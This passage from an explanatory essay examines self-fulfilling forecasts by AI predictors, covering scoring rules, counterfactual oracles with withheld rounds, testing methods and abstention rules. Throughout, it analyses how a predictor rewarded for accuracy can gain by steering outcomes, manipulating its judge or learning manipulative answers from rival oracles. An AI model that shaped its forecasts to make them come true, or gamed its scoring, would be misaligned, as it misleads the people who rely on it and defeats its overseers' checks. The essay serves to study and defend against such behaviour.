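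The pause example meets the conditions if readers don't overshoot. Applying g repeatedly, starting from 30%, gives 38%, 42.8%, then 45.7%, approaching 50%. The predictor would announce "30% to 50%". If readers act on any number in that range, the true chance will be between 38% and 50%, and if everyone ignores the forecast, it stays at 30%.

The theorem doesn't cover the catastrophe warning, because the risk falls as the forecast rises, but we can work out the range directly. It has to include 20%, the risk if nothing is announced, and 4%, the risk after an announcement of 20%. Announcing any number between 4% and 20% leads to a risk between 4% and 16.8%, which is already in the range. If readers don't overshoot, announcing the whole range also leads to a risk inside it, so the answer is "4% to 20%". Heitzig's separate result for straight-line reactions gives the same range if readers respond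 to its midpoint, 12%, which would lead to a risk of 10.4%.

Each example has only one self-consistent answer, so the predictor doesn't have to choose between answers, and giving a range loses a lot of precision. But the range does allow for people paying less attention than expected. If the reaction to the warning were only half as strong as expected, announcing 11% would leave the risk at about 16%, which is inside the range. For questions like these, an operator could reasonably publish the single self-consistent answer and add the range. The range is more valuable for questions such as the startup's, where a single number would commit the predictor to one future.

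A range like "4% to 20%" covers only the effects of different readings of the forecast, and assumes that the predictor knows the reaction function exactly. Readers could easily mistake it for a margin of error, but it leaves out the predictor's ordinary uncertainty about AI.

### Why rewarding accuracy isn't enough

The bank-run example showed that a system rewarded for accuracy may give a false forecast rather than a self-consistent one. The table uses the same squared penalty for the pause and the warning.

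| Question | Announced | True chance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| Pause | 30% (removed answer) | 38% | 0.242 |
| Pause | 50% (self-consistent) | 50% | 0.250 |
| Pause | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |
| Warning | 11% (self-consistent) | 11% | 0.099 |
| Warning | 20% (removed answer) | 4% | 0.064 |
| Warning | 23% | 1.6% | 0.062 |

In the pause example, the only accurate announcement has the worst expected penalty. The system minimizes its expected penalty by announcing either 0% or 100%. Both are wrong by 20 points and have the same expected penalty, though the first makes a pause unlikely and the second makes it likely. In the warning example, the system does best by exaggerating the risk to 23%, which nearly eliminates the catastrophe. This outcome happens to be good for everyone, unlike the bank run.

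This happens because a small shift away from a self-consistent answer costs almost nothing in accuracy, whereas its effect on the outcome starts at once. If the shift makes the outcome easier to predict, the system gains by it. In symbols, moving the announcement up slightly from a self-consistent p changes the penalty at a rate of

g′(p) × (1 − 2p),

where g′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. The rate is zero only if people don't react at that point or if p is exactly 50%, and the pause example shows that even 50% can be the worst choice. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Under fairly mild assumptions about which reaction functions are likely, the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

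They also show that with this penalty, the error of the best-scoring report is at most the steepest slope of g times the report's distance from 50%. If every 10-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by at most half a point, the error can't exceed 2.5 points. That may be acceptable for a forecast that few people read.

If we know a limit on how steep the reaction to a forecast is, we can design a different scoring rule for yes-or-no questions whose highest-scoring forecast is as close to accurate as we like. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that any such rule must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained with it might forecast well near two-thirds and badly near a half. The rule would also still favor either the highest or the lowest self-consistent answer. With three or more outcomes, such as which of three developers wins a race, no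 scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourages experts from manipulating events, at least within its model of yes-or-no forecasts.

Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring a forecast p by its gap from g(p), the probability that announcing p brings about, instead of comparing p with the outcome. We can't observe g(p) directly. To estimate the squared gap for a yes-or-no event, we would need at least two independent outcomes under the same announcement. If y₁ and y₂ are 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the average of (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) is (g(p) − p)². This could work for forecasts about thousands of similar loans, but we will see only one outcome for whether a leading developer pauses next year.

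### Learning the answer by repetition

Another approach is to publish a forecast, see what happens, retrain the system on the result and publish again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this settles on a unique self-consistent answer if people's reactions aren't too strong. With the squared penalty and a single probability, the condition is that the slope of g always stays safely below 1 in size. Both of our examples meet it:

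- For the pause, the forecasts go 30%, 38%, 42.8%, 45.7%, and so on. Each round removes 40% of the remaining gap, and the forecast is within one point of 50% after six rounds.
- For the warning, they go 20%, 4%, 16.8%, 6.6%, 14.8%, and so on. Each round overshoots and removes only 20% of the gap, so it takes ten rounds to get within one point of 11%.

When the slope is larger, the process may never settle. In the example where the event is certain if the forecast is below 50% and impossible if it is above, the forecasts alternate between 100% and 0% forever. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender that repeatedly retrained a model to predict who would default, while applicants adjusted details such as their number of credit lines to look safer. Retraining converged when the applicants' adjustments were small enough. The researchers used real credit data but invented the applicants'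 reactions.

Retraining of this kind avoids the incentive to steer, because at each step the system fits outcomes that have already happened. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several similar methods, including prediction markets in which no trader has much weight, also end at or near self-consistent answers. If there are several such answers, the starting point determines which one the system reaches. In the bank-run example, a first forecast of 59% leads to 10%, and one of 61% leads to 90%. The system isn't steering toward either answer, but customers may lose their savings because of where it happened to start.

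Perdomo's 2025 result holds even when reactions to a forecast are neither smooth nor weak. It shows that a learner can always efficiently find calibrated forecasts, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The method picks at random among forecasting rules learned from past rounds. If a forecast of 50% makes an event impossible and any lower forecast makes it certain, a forecaster could announce 49% half the time and 50% the other half. The event would then happen half the time, close to the average forecast of 49.5%. But anyone who saw the announced number would know for certain whether the event would happen.

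Perdomo therefore warns that calibrated forecasts can be useless, and proves that in some cases they explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the worst possible expected penalty. Similarly, the self-consistent forecast of 50% in the pause example had the worst penalty in the table. We can't tell from the score whether that is a fault, because a forecaster that announced 100% would score better only by making a pause more likely.

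All these methods need many rounds, and more data improve the result only slowly. In Perdomo's method, halving the error takes about four times as many observed outcomes. Even one round of the retraining above requires measuring the true probability after an announcement, which would take many comparable pauses or catastrophes. For rare events, the predictor can only simulate the rounds using an estimate of g, so the accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

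### Nobody has measured the reaction to such a forecast

The 0.6 and 0.8 in the examples are invented because nobody has data on how people react when a predictor they trust forecasts an unprecedented event in AI. The evidence from individuals' small choices and financial markets doesn't show how strongly a laboratory or government would react.

How much this matters depends on the direction of the reaction. If the slope in the pause example could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, the self-consistent answer, which is 0.2 divided by 1 minus the slope, could be anywhere from 40% to 67%. For the warning, the answer is 0.2 divided by 1 plus the size of the slope, so it stays between 9% and 14% even if that size could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.2. Reactions that push an event the way the forecast points magnify our mistakes, while reactions to a heeded warning partly correct them.

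Publishing a slightly wrong answer does less damage than these ranges suggest. If the operator announces 50% for the pause and the slope turns out to be 0.5 or 0.7, the true chance is 45% or 55%. An operator can work out the true chance after a given announcement under weak, moderate and strong reactions, and publish the number if the true chance is close enough to it in all three cases. This check covers only the reactions the operator thinks of, and readers might react in the opposite direction to the one assumed. For example, a developer might respond to a forecast that a rival will probably pause by speeding up to take the lead.

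Even a good measurement of how people reacted to one forecast might not help with the next. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same forecast produces the same reaction whenever it is made. That is plausible for loan applicants over a few months. But the first trusted warning of an AI catastrophe could lead to new laws, or to a costly pause that many people later attribute to a false alarm. After either, a second warning with the same number would get a different response.

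## Check the answers against what happens

A single outcome is very little evidence of whether a probability was right. If an operator announces a 50% chance that a leading AI developer will pause, and the developer pauses, the true chance could still have been 20% or 90%. Testing a predictor takes many forecasts of the same kind, each compared with what happened in the world it describes. Some kinds of answer can't be tested this way because the world they describe never exists.

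| Answer | What to compare it with | Difficulty with questions about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Removed answer, with only this answer unread | Outcomes when the operator withholds the answer | Few withheld answers and long waits |
| Removed answer, with the whole class of systems absent | Nothing anyone can observe | The class already exists |
| Conditional forecast | The outcome, if the condition comes true | The other branch never happens |
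| Self-consistent answer | Outcomes after publication | Passing doesn't show how far the forecast caused the outcome |
| Range | Outcomes with and without publication | A wide range is hard to fail |

### How withheld rounds work

The best-known way to test a removed answer, and to train a system to give one, is the counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke. ("Oracle" is an older name for an AI that only answers questions.) It works like this:

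1. Someone asks a question that a machine can settle later, such as what a company's profit will be.
2. The system records its answer before anyone reads it.
3. A random draw decides, with a small probability, that the answer stays hidden. This makes it a withheld round.
4. On a withheld round, an automated judge waits for the outcome and scores the answer.
5. On any other round, the system gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

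The reward is I × S(F, o), where o is the answer, F is the outcome and S is a proper scoring rule. I is 1 when o is withheld and 0 otherwise. The system does best by giving the expected value of F given that nobody reads o.

The judge has to be automated because a person marking the answer could be influenced by it. The design is safe only if the system can't manipulate the judge either.

The questions also have to be ones that somebody will settle on a withheld round. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment even when they haven't seen the answer. Similarly, a laboratory that asks whether a safety technique will work has to try the technique on withheld rounds, even if it would have skipped the technique after seeing the answer.

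### One scored answer a year

Suppose people ask a predictor 100 questions about AI each year, and the operator withholds each answer with a 1% probability. The judge then scores one answer a year on average, and none in 37% of years.

One scored answer a year is far too few to check the predictor. To tell whether events it puts at 30% happen 30% of the time rather than 40%, we would need roughly 80 scored answers, all close to 30%, which would take about 80 years. Withholding 20% of answers would cut the wait to about four years, but one asker in five would get no answer, perhaps on the question that mattered most. We also can't score a forecast for 2035 until then, unless the event happens sooner.

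Forecasts of rare events are even harder to check. Sempere (2023) points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year takes 50 years on average to arrive. Until it does, a forecaster who says 0% has a better record than one who correctly says 2%. There is about an even chance that the catastrophe won't happen in the first 34 years.

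An operator could get more scored answers by adding everyday questions. With a million questions a year about sales and the weather, withholding 1% of the answers gives 10,000 scores, which is plenty for training. But those scores measure skill at forecasting sales and the weather, and we would have to assume that this skill extends to forecasting AI.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are withheld only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so the operator never has to hide a real one. But imaginary rounds produce no real outcomes, so they can't be used to check whether the system accurately models what happens when an answer goes unread.

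### What a withheld answer leaves in place

Hiding one answer tests only the narrowest way of removing the predictor's influence, in which nobody reads that answer. The predictor still exists, people still read its other 99 answers, researchers still use it, and rivals still copy it. If the operator hides the answer to "Will AI research be fully automated by the end of 2029?" but publishes the one for 2028, most of that influence remains.

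Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions in one withheld round, with their scores added together. Hiding all the timeline questions at once would fix the 2028 problem. To test what happens when nobody reads any answer, the operator would have to switch off the whole service at random for as long as the questions run. A three-year shutdown would give only one observation of the world without the service.

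No round can test the condition "no such system exists". *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that building one oracle is presumably evidence that others could exist. Even if the developer destroyed the system, competitors would know that someone had built it. An answer about a world without such systems therefore depends entirely on the predictor's causal model.

Even the narrow test can fail if people can consult another predictor. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after withholding the first one's answer. The first oracle could anticipate this, and would then forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer.

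The same thing can happen by accident if two developers each run a counterfactual oracle with separate draws. Each system trains on rounds in which people read the other's forecast, so the two could learn manipulative answers from each other. With independent 1% draws, both forecasts are withheld on about one question in 10,000, or once a century at 100 questions a year. If the developers shared a single draw, both would be withheld about once a year.

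### Could a capable system find self-fulfilling answers anyway?

Withheld rounds remove the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts, but a capable system might discover such forecasts anyway. It could learn from history that predicting a bank run can cause one, and work out which announcements would be self-fulfilling today.

Training pushes the system away from self-fulfilling answers, even if it can predict exactly how publishing them would make them come true. Suppose the chance of a run is 20% if nobody reads the forecast and 90% if the newspaper prints "90%". On a round where the forecast is withheld, the chance is 20%, so answering 90% has an expected squared penalty of 0.65, compared with 0.16 for answering 20%.

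This reply depends on the system not knowing which rounds count. If it could tell in advance that people would read an answer, its reward would be zero whatever it said, and it would have no incentive to give the honest number. The random draw that decides whether a round counts should therefore happen after the system answers, using a source it can't predict.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises a harder problem. A system may treat its own prediction as evidence about things the prediction doesn't cause, and choose the prediction that would be the best news. For example, a predictor might reason that similar systems will answer as it does, so a calm forecast from it means calm forecasts from all of them. Withholding one predictor's answer doesn't help, because people still read the others. A system that ignored both this kind of influence and ordinary causal influence would be ideal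 for safety, but the post argues that such a system is unlikely to arise by default and that nobody knows how to make it more likely.

An extreme version of the objection is that a superintelligent system might predict text that a hidden, hostile AI had planted to corrupt it. This seems far-fetched, and the objection is much weaker for a predictor that gives only a probability for a stated event than for one that writes freely.

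Withheld rounds don't prove that a system will never steer, because whether it steers also depends on how it internally represents the missing answer, which scores don't measure.

### Why ordinary accuracy scores mislead

If people act on predictors' published forecasts, comparing those forecasts with what happened can rank the predictors in the wrong order.

Suppose 100 laboratories read one predictor's forecast that each has an 80% chance of having its model's weights stolen within a year. They tighten security, and only 10 have weights stolen. Investors read another predictor's forecast that each of 100 AI startups has a 90% chance of failing. They pull out, and 90 startups fail. If nobody had read the forecasts, 80 laboratories would have had weights stolen, but only 40 startups would have failed.

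| Forecast | Announced | True rate when read | Penalty when read | True rate when unread | Penalty when unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | 80% | 10% | 0.58 | 80% | 0.16 |
| Startup failure | 90% | 90% | 0.09 | 40% | 0.49 |

Answering 50% to everything would give a penalty of 0.25. Under the ordinary score, the warning that prevented 70 thefts scores much worse than that, while the forecast that ruined 50 startups looks excellent. Scoring both on withheld rounds would reverse their order.

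The ordinary score correctly measures how well each predicted number matched what happened, but it is a poor measure of what information the predictor had, and a worse one of whether its answers helped. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* says that when we ask an oracle to identify future risks, we want its predictions to become self-negating prophecies. A predictor whose warnings lead people to prevent the harm will accumulate apparent false alarms, much as critics of the Ebola projection counted it as a failure.

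A skilled predictor can also score badly even when it gives no warnings. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's company-profit experiment, even a network that was perfect on unread answers would miss published profits by up to 7.5, with an average squared error of about 19.

Choosing between predictors on ordinary scores is therefore risky as well as uninformative, because it favours those whose forecasts push events towards the predicted outcome. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, quotes the writer Carissa Véliz on the extreme case, which is that you can be certain where someone will be tomorrow only if you make them be there.

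### Indirect tests

Since direct tests of AI questions are so slow, an operator has to rely on several weaker ones.

The most informative check is to choose at random which forecasts to publish, on questions where little is at stake. Suppose a predictor is instructed to leave out the effect of publishing its forecasts, and it gives each of 2,000 software projects a 60% chance of finishing on time. The operator then tells a random half of the teams. If 61% of the uninformed teams and 70% of the informed teams finish on time, the forecast was about right for teams that didn't see it, and publishing it added 9 percentage points, give or take about 4. If the figures are 50% and 60% instead, the predictor included the effect of its own announcement despite its instructions.

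Without randomisation, a forecast's effect on the outcome is generally impossible to separate from other influences. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang explain why in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. A forecast is usually a fixed function of the evidence, so every case with the same evidence gets the same forecast, and we never see what a different one would have done. Randomness in the forecasts solves this, provided someone records what each person was told.

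Rounding can help too. If a predictor publishes only multiples of 10%, two projects with almost identical prospects, at 64.9% and 65.1%, get forecasts of 60% and 70%. Comparing many such pairs shows how people react to a higher forecast, and the operator never has to publish one that differs from the predictor's estimate by more than rounding.

To test a predictor's advice about research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the project it recommends and another picked at random, then seeing how much better the recommended one does. All these trials can show whether a predictor handles its influence correctly on small questions. The size of the reaction to a forecast won't carry over to large ones, because a parliament responds differently than a software team does.

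**Old data.** An operator can also take a model whose training data ends in 2024 and ask it about AI in 2025 and 2026. Nobody read those answers before the events, so the outcomes can be used to score forecasts that are meant to exclude only the influence of the answer itself. Scoring hundreds of them takes an afternoon, but it is difficult to keep later information out. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found it surprisingly hard to enforce a cutoff when a model can search for news, and built a separate system to detect leaks. They also tested their forecaster on live questions, whose outcomes could not leak because they had not happened yet.

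Models with different training cutoffs are also hard to compare. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, notes that a model trained closer to the events knows the news of the period better and can search more precisely, even if it doesn't know what happened. Old data also can't show what would have happened without predictors. A model trained before predictors existed can forecast a world without them, but its forecasts are checked against the real world, which predictors have influenced. Its error therefore mixes that influence with ordinary mistakes.

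Checking for consistency takes even less work. The operator can ask about the same removal in ten different wordings and compare the answers. It can also ask for the risk if a warning is published, the risk if it isn't, the chance of publication and the overall risk, and check that the first three imply the fourth. Both checks require repeated runs, because Alur and colleagues found that individual forecasts vary so much between runs that averaging many was essential. If the operator has run each wording only once, a 5-point gap between two of them may be noise.

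They also found that language models hedge towards 50%, for example giving 60% for an event whose true probability is 85%. This hedging could shrink the gap between a removed answer and an actual-world answer, making an influential predictor look harmless. Inconsistent answers prove that something is wrong, but a set of answers may be consistent and still share the same mistake.

Evaluators could also compare the predictor with forecasters whose answers nobody acts on, such as a panel that seals its forecasts before the predictor publishes. If the predictor ties with the panel on earthquakes but easily beats it on AI funding, its influence may explain the difference, but so may better information about AI funding. Evaluators can find out by withholding some of the predictor's answers on AI funding.

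A simulated world avoids many of these problems. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, as many times as they like. They could test self-removal the same way, by showing the players a forecast, then reloading the game and hiding it. They could also replay the game without a predictor, which no real-world experiment allows. However, skill in the game may not carry over to real politics.

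### How good AI forecasters are now

On ordinary questions, the best AI forecasters are about as good as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points.

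The result depends on which bots are chosen. A team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

The Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, provides similar evidence. Each season has about fifty questions, such as who will win Nepal's elections, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. People took the top two places in the spring of 2026, and an AI came third. As of 20 August, bots were first, fourth and fifth in the summer contest, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had since won a seasonal Cup for the first time. With only about fifty questions, luck plays a large part in who comes first.

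In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own, larger test. Harford gives scores of 68.8 for the best AI and 68.9 for a typical superforecaster, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for how hard the newer questions are.

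Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus's contests use only short-term questions, which limits what we can conclude from them. Good Judgment has a financial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the point is sound. Alexander adds that AIs from about a year ago did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that both AI and human forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

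Even a perfect score in these contests wouldn't show whether a system accounts for its own influence, which is the main question. A bot's tournament entry doesn't affect how people in Nepal vote, so the removed answer and the actual-world answer are the same. A system that ignores its own influence therefore gets the same score as one that models it perfectly.

The difference appears once people start to listen to the predictor, for example because it has won tournaments. In a simple model that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues analyse, the outcome moves by a fixed amount for each point of the forecast. Suppose that amount is 0.6 points, as in the pause example, and a newly trusted predictor gives forecasts 30 points higher than the ones people used to hear. A system that learned only from the old outcomes will then be 18 points too low, however accurate it was before.

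## Decide whether to answer, rephrase or refuse

AI forecasts take so long to check that an operator usually has to decide what to do with an answer before anyone knows how good it is. The operator can release the answer, ask the predictor a different question, or refuse to answer.

The simplest policy is to ask only questions whose answers the predictor can't affect. This allows questions about asteroids, mathematics and the past, but rules out nearly all questions about the future of AI. It is also a poor guide to which questions are dangerous. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor's answer can't change the chemistry, so the policy allows the question, even though the answer could get people killed. Yet the policy forbids a public warning about an AI catastrophe, because people might act on the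 warning and prevent the catastrophe.

A forecast that changes nothing may also be useless to the person who asked for it. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) studied models that help doctors choose treatments. They showed that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it hasn't changed the outcomes, so it didn't help them choose treatments. The same goes for a catastrophe forecast meant to prompt precautions. But an insurer can use a forecast to set a good price without changing the risk.

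### LawZero's abstention rule

LawZero's rule looks at harm instead of influence. The designers name a harmful event H. The Predictor then estimates the probability of H if the surrounding software releases the answer q, and the probability if it releases "noprediction". The software converts both to log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and abstains if

logit P(H given that it releases q) − logit P(H given that it abstains) ≥ α.

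The designers choose the threshold α. In the toxin example, the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps work and a 30% chance that telling the user so would cause a harmful event. Because 30% is above α, the software withholds the 55%.

Using log-odds makes the rule stricter for rare disasters than for likely ones. An answer that would raise the risk from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by 0.70, while one that would raise it from 40% to 50% increases them by only 0.41. With α at 0.5, the software withholds the first answer and releases the second, even though the second adds ten times as much risk. An operator who cares about expected deaths should also limit the increase in percentage points.

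The rule also never requires a release. In the earlier example of a published warning, the risk of catastrophe was 20% if the operator said nothing and 16.4% if it published. The rule permits the operator to publish, but also to stay silent and leave the risk 3.6 points higher. Withholding carries its own risk for many forecasts about AI. Bengio and colleagues state that their framework assumes withholding is the cautious choice, and that the threshold needs separate analysis in cases where it carries such a risk.

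The risk from small releases can also add up. Suppose ten answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.1, and α is 0.2. Each answer is within the limit, but if their effects accumulate, a 1% risk becomes 2.7%. Bengio and colleagues set a second limit on the total risk from everything the system releases, and suggest dividing a risk budget among its answers. They leave the details to future work. A service that updates its AI timelines every week would need such a budget from the start.

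The weak point is that the same Predictor supplies both the forecast and the estimate of the forecast's effects. If it misjudges how laboratories will react, it can produce a wrong forecast and also fail to reject it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that runs a podcast, Bengio described another ground for refusal that would help here. The system would estimate how reliable its own answer is, and reject the question if the estimate is too low.

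Heitzig suggests estimating the harm as a range, so that the software can release an answer, abstain, or defer to a person. For example, if an operator will accept a risk of at most 5% from an answer, the software could release an answer with an estimated risk of 1% to 3%, abstain if the estimate is 6% to 9%, and defer if it is 3% to 8%.

### Is influence a reason to refuse?

Heitzig worries about letting the predictor choose among several self-consistent answers. He doesn't think its influence is a problem in itself, because people consult a predictor to be informed, and so to be influenced.

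This is convincing for his example of a founder who asks about her own company. She wants to change her plans, and most of the consequences fall on her and on investors who chose to be involved. But a forecast about AI also affects people who never asked for it. If a laboratory reads that it is behind and cuts its safety testing, everyone else bears part of the risk. Harm to third parties can therefore be a good reason to refuse, even though influence alone is a poor one.

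Accuracy doesn't prevent such harm. In *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, Góis studied a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which a group faces a shared disaster unless enough members help prevent it. Making predictions of the group's behaviour as accurate as possible can leave the group worse off.

The case for refusing is strongest when developers are racing each other. In the two-team model from earlier, the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 80% when both teams learn how close they are. An operator with good reason to think a real race works like that shouldn't publish the gap between the developers, however accurate the forecast.

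Refusing on the grounds that nobody knows how people will react to a forecast is harder to justify. That uncertainty is a reason for caution if silence is normal and its effects are familiar, as when a new predictor has never commented on AI laws. But once officials expect a forecast every quarter, nobody knows how they will react to a missing one either. Heitzig's method treats a refusal as another possible answer that people will react to, and an operator should do the same.

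Refusing to answer is sometimes a way to limit the operator's power. Researchers call a firm's ability to change people's behaviour through its predictions "performative power". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of an app that predicts traffic and recommends routes. To measure the firm's power over a city, an investigator would estimate how traffic would change if the app recommended different routes. The operator of a trusted AI predictor could have similar power over investment and legislation, and it would also choose which questions to answer and when.

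But refusing to publish doesn't reduce that power if the operator's own staff still read the answer. The answer gives them information nobody else has, which they could use to trade shares, lobby or plan their own research. To give up the power, the operator has to avoid asking the question, or seal the answer so that its staff can't read it either.

### What a refusal gives away

People can learn a lot from a refusal if they know what usually prompts one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the predictor's answer to a question is alarming. The operator withholds every alarming answer, and withholds 5% of the others for unrelated reasons. The chance that a withheld answer is alarming is then

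0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 69%.

A refusal would therefore frighten people almost as much as the answer, without giving them any details to act on. If the operator also withheld a random 20% of the answers it would otherwise release, the figure would fall to 32%. If it decided which topics to refuse before the predictor answered anything, the figure would stay at 10%.

LawZero's rule can't avoid this problem entirely, because the decision to abstain depends on the answer. A good Predictor would at least include the alarm that "noprediction" causes when it estimates the risk of abstaining. For questions about AI, it is usually safer to refuse whole topics than to decide based on each answer.

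Refusing may also lead people to rely on other forecasters. Suppose publishing a careful forecast would raise the risk of a disaster by 1 point because rivals would hurry. If the operator refuses, there is an 80% chance that people will turn to a cruder forecast that raises the risk by 1.5 points. Refusing then adds 1.2 points on average, so publishing the careful forecast is safer. This assumes that people would listen to the careful forecast instead of the crude one. If they would hear both, publishing only adds to the risk. The argument is also weak for a predictor with a much better record than any other, since other forecasts would influence people less.

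### Publishing short timelines

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project keep publishing short timelines, most recently alongside their call for a pause. The main argument for publishing is that a government can't prepare for a date it hasn't been told about.

Critics of *AI 2027* worry that forecasts like it encourage racing, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model gives that worry some support. But their model is about how teams compare with each other, and a forecast that AI research will be automated in 2028 doesn't reveal which team is ahead.

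The decision depends largely on who would learn something new from the date. The leading laboratories can already see their own unreleased systems, so a public forecast probably tells them less than it tells governments, investors and smaller developers. Investors and smaller developers may speed up AI development, while governments are best placed to slow it down. If independent forecasters stop publishing, the public will have to rely on dates from developers such as Anthropic, which are competing in the AI race.

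On balance, an operator should publish timelines but not rank developers or say how far apart they are. The case for publishing timelines is weaker if governments mostly respond to short ones by racing.

### The duties of whoever runs the predictor

In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue that predictive systems that shape events create new responsibilities for developers, deployers, regulators and policymakers. They call on researchers to study the ethics of such systems, which has received much less attention than bias and discrimination.

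*Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2024) examines software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. A high score can lead to a prison sentence, and prison can make people more likely to offend again. If they do, the score looks correct, even though acting on it helped cause the crime. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen conclude that developers and users have to find out how such a tool affects the outcomes it predicts, account for those effects in their decisions, and answer for the harm if they don't.

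One of their cases shows how easy it is to miss a forecast's influence. A Wisconsin court cited a high risk score when it refused Eric Loomis probation. The court later said it would have imposed the same sentence without considering the score. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen object that we also need to know what it would have done with a different score. A judge might give the same sentence after a high score as after no score, but a lighter one after a low score. Similarly, a minister who says "I would have voted for the bill anyway" hasn't shown that the forecast had no influence, because the minister might have voted differently after a different forecast.

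These duties can't wait until a forecast turns out wrong. King and Mertens point out that a self-fulfilling prophecy produces no error signal, so neither people nor machines detect the mistake, and it is hard to hold anyone accountable for the result.

A reasonable way to divide responsibility for a predictor of AI would be for the developer to test whether it models its own influence, and for the operator to estimate and disclose the effect of each major release. Regulators could then check those estimates and require randomised trials on low-stakes questions. Officials who act on a forecast should record that they did, because otherwise nobody can estimate its effect later.

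### Four tests

An operator can take each question through four tests:

1. **How large is the predictor's influence?** Compare the largest plausible shift in the outcome with the forecast's ordinary error, and with the change that would alter someone's decision. If the shift is much smaller than both, use the removed answer and go straight to the fourth test.
2. **Does the removal describe a coherent world?** The event must still be able to happen there, and everything before the start date must stay the same. If not, choose a narrower removal or ask a conditional question.
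3. **Can anyone estimate the reactions?** The operator needs at least their direction and a limit on their size. With those, it can give a range. Without them, it should make the reaction part of the question, or refuse.
4. **Who will read the answer, and what could they do with it?** This is where LawZero's rule belongs. A question can pass the other tests and still fail here, as the toxin question does.

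The procedure has a precedent in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works on performative prediction. Fybish and Susnjak rate each system low, medium or high on how strongly its predictions change the world and on how serious the results are. Music recommendations, for example, have medium strength and low impact, while credit scores are high on both. They advise putting human governance ahead of automatic retraining in every high-impact case. They admit that the ratings are subjective.

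Their definition of strength needs changing for AI forecasts. They measure how far a system changes the data it will later be trained or evaluated on. A trading model that exploits a market once and changes it permanently counts as low strength, because there is no continuing loop. A single forecast that changed the fate of an AI law could count as low strength for the same reason. It is better to measure how much a forecast changes the probability of the event it predicts.

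The rating also applies to a single question rather than to a whole system or subject. Fybish and Susnjak say a hurricane forecast has negligible performative impact, since it can't alter the storm's path. But a forecast of how many people the hurricane will kill could be badly wrong if everyone reads it and evacuates.

### Four questions about AI

The table applies the tests to four questions. The numbers in the discussion below are illustrative, and most come from earlier examples.

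| Question | Influence | Removed world | Reactions | Readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will the top score on a given benchmark be next quarter? | Small | Coherent | Hardly matter | Mostly developers and analysts | Removed answer |
| When will AI research be automated? | Moderate | Coherent if only this answer is unread | Direction unclear, size roughly limited | Laboratories, investors, governments | Range |
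| Will a given AI law pass? | Possibly very large | Coherent | Depend on which side responds | Both sides of the campaign | Conditional forecast |
| What is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035? | Unknown, possibly large | Coherent but easy to misread | Nobody can estimate them well | Everyone | Refusal of a single figure |

Three months leaves little time to train a new model in response to a forecast of the benchmark score. Suppose the predictor forecasts 72% on the assumption that nobody reads its answer, similar forecasts usually miss by 4 points, and no plausible reaction would move the score by more than 1 point. The operator can publish 72% and say that it leaves out any reaction to the forecast. The forecast should still include the predictor's other effects, since laboratories may be using it to improve the models that will take the test. The decision to publish would change if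 a large contract depended on the score, because developers would then have a reason to aim for whatever score was published.

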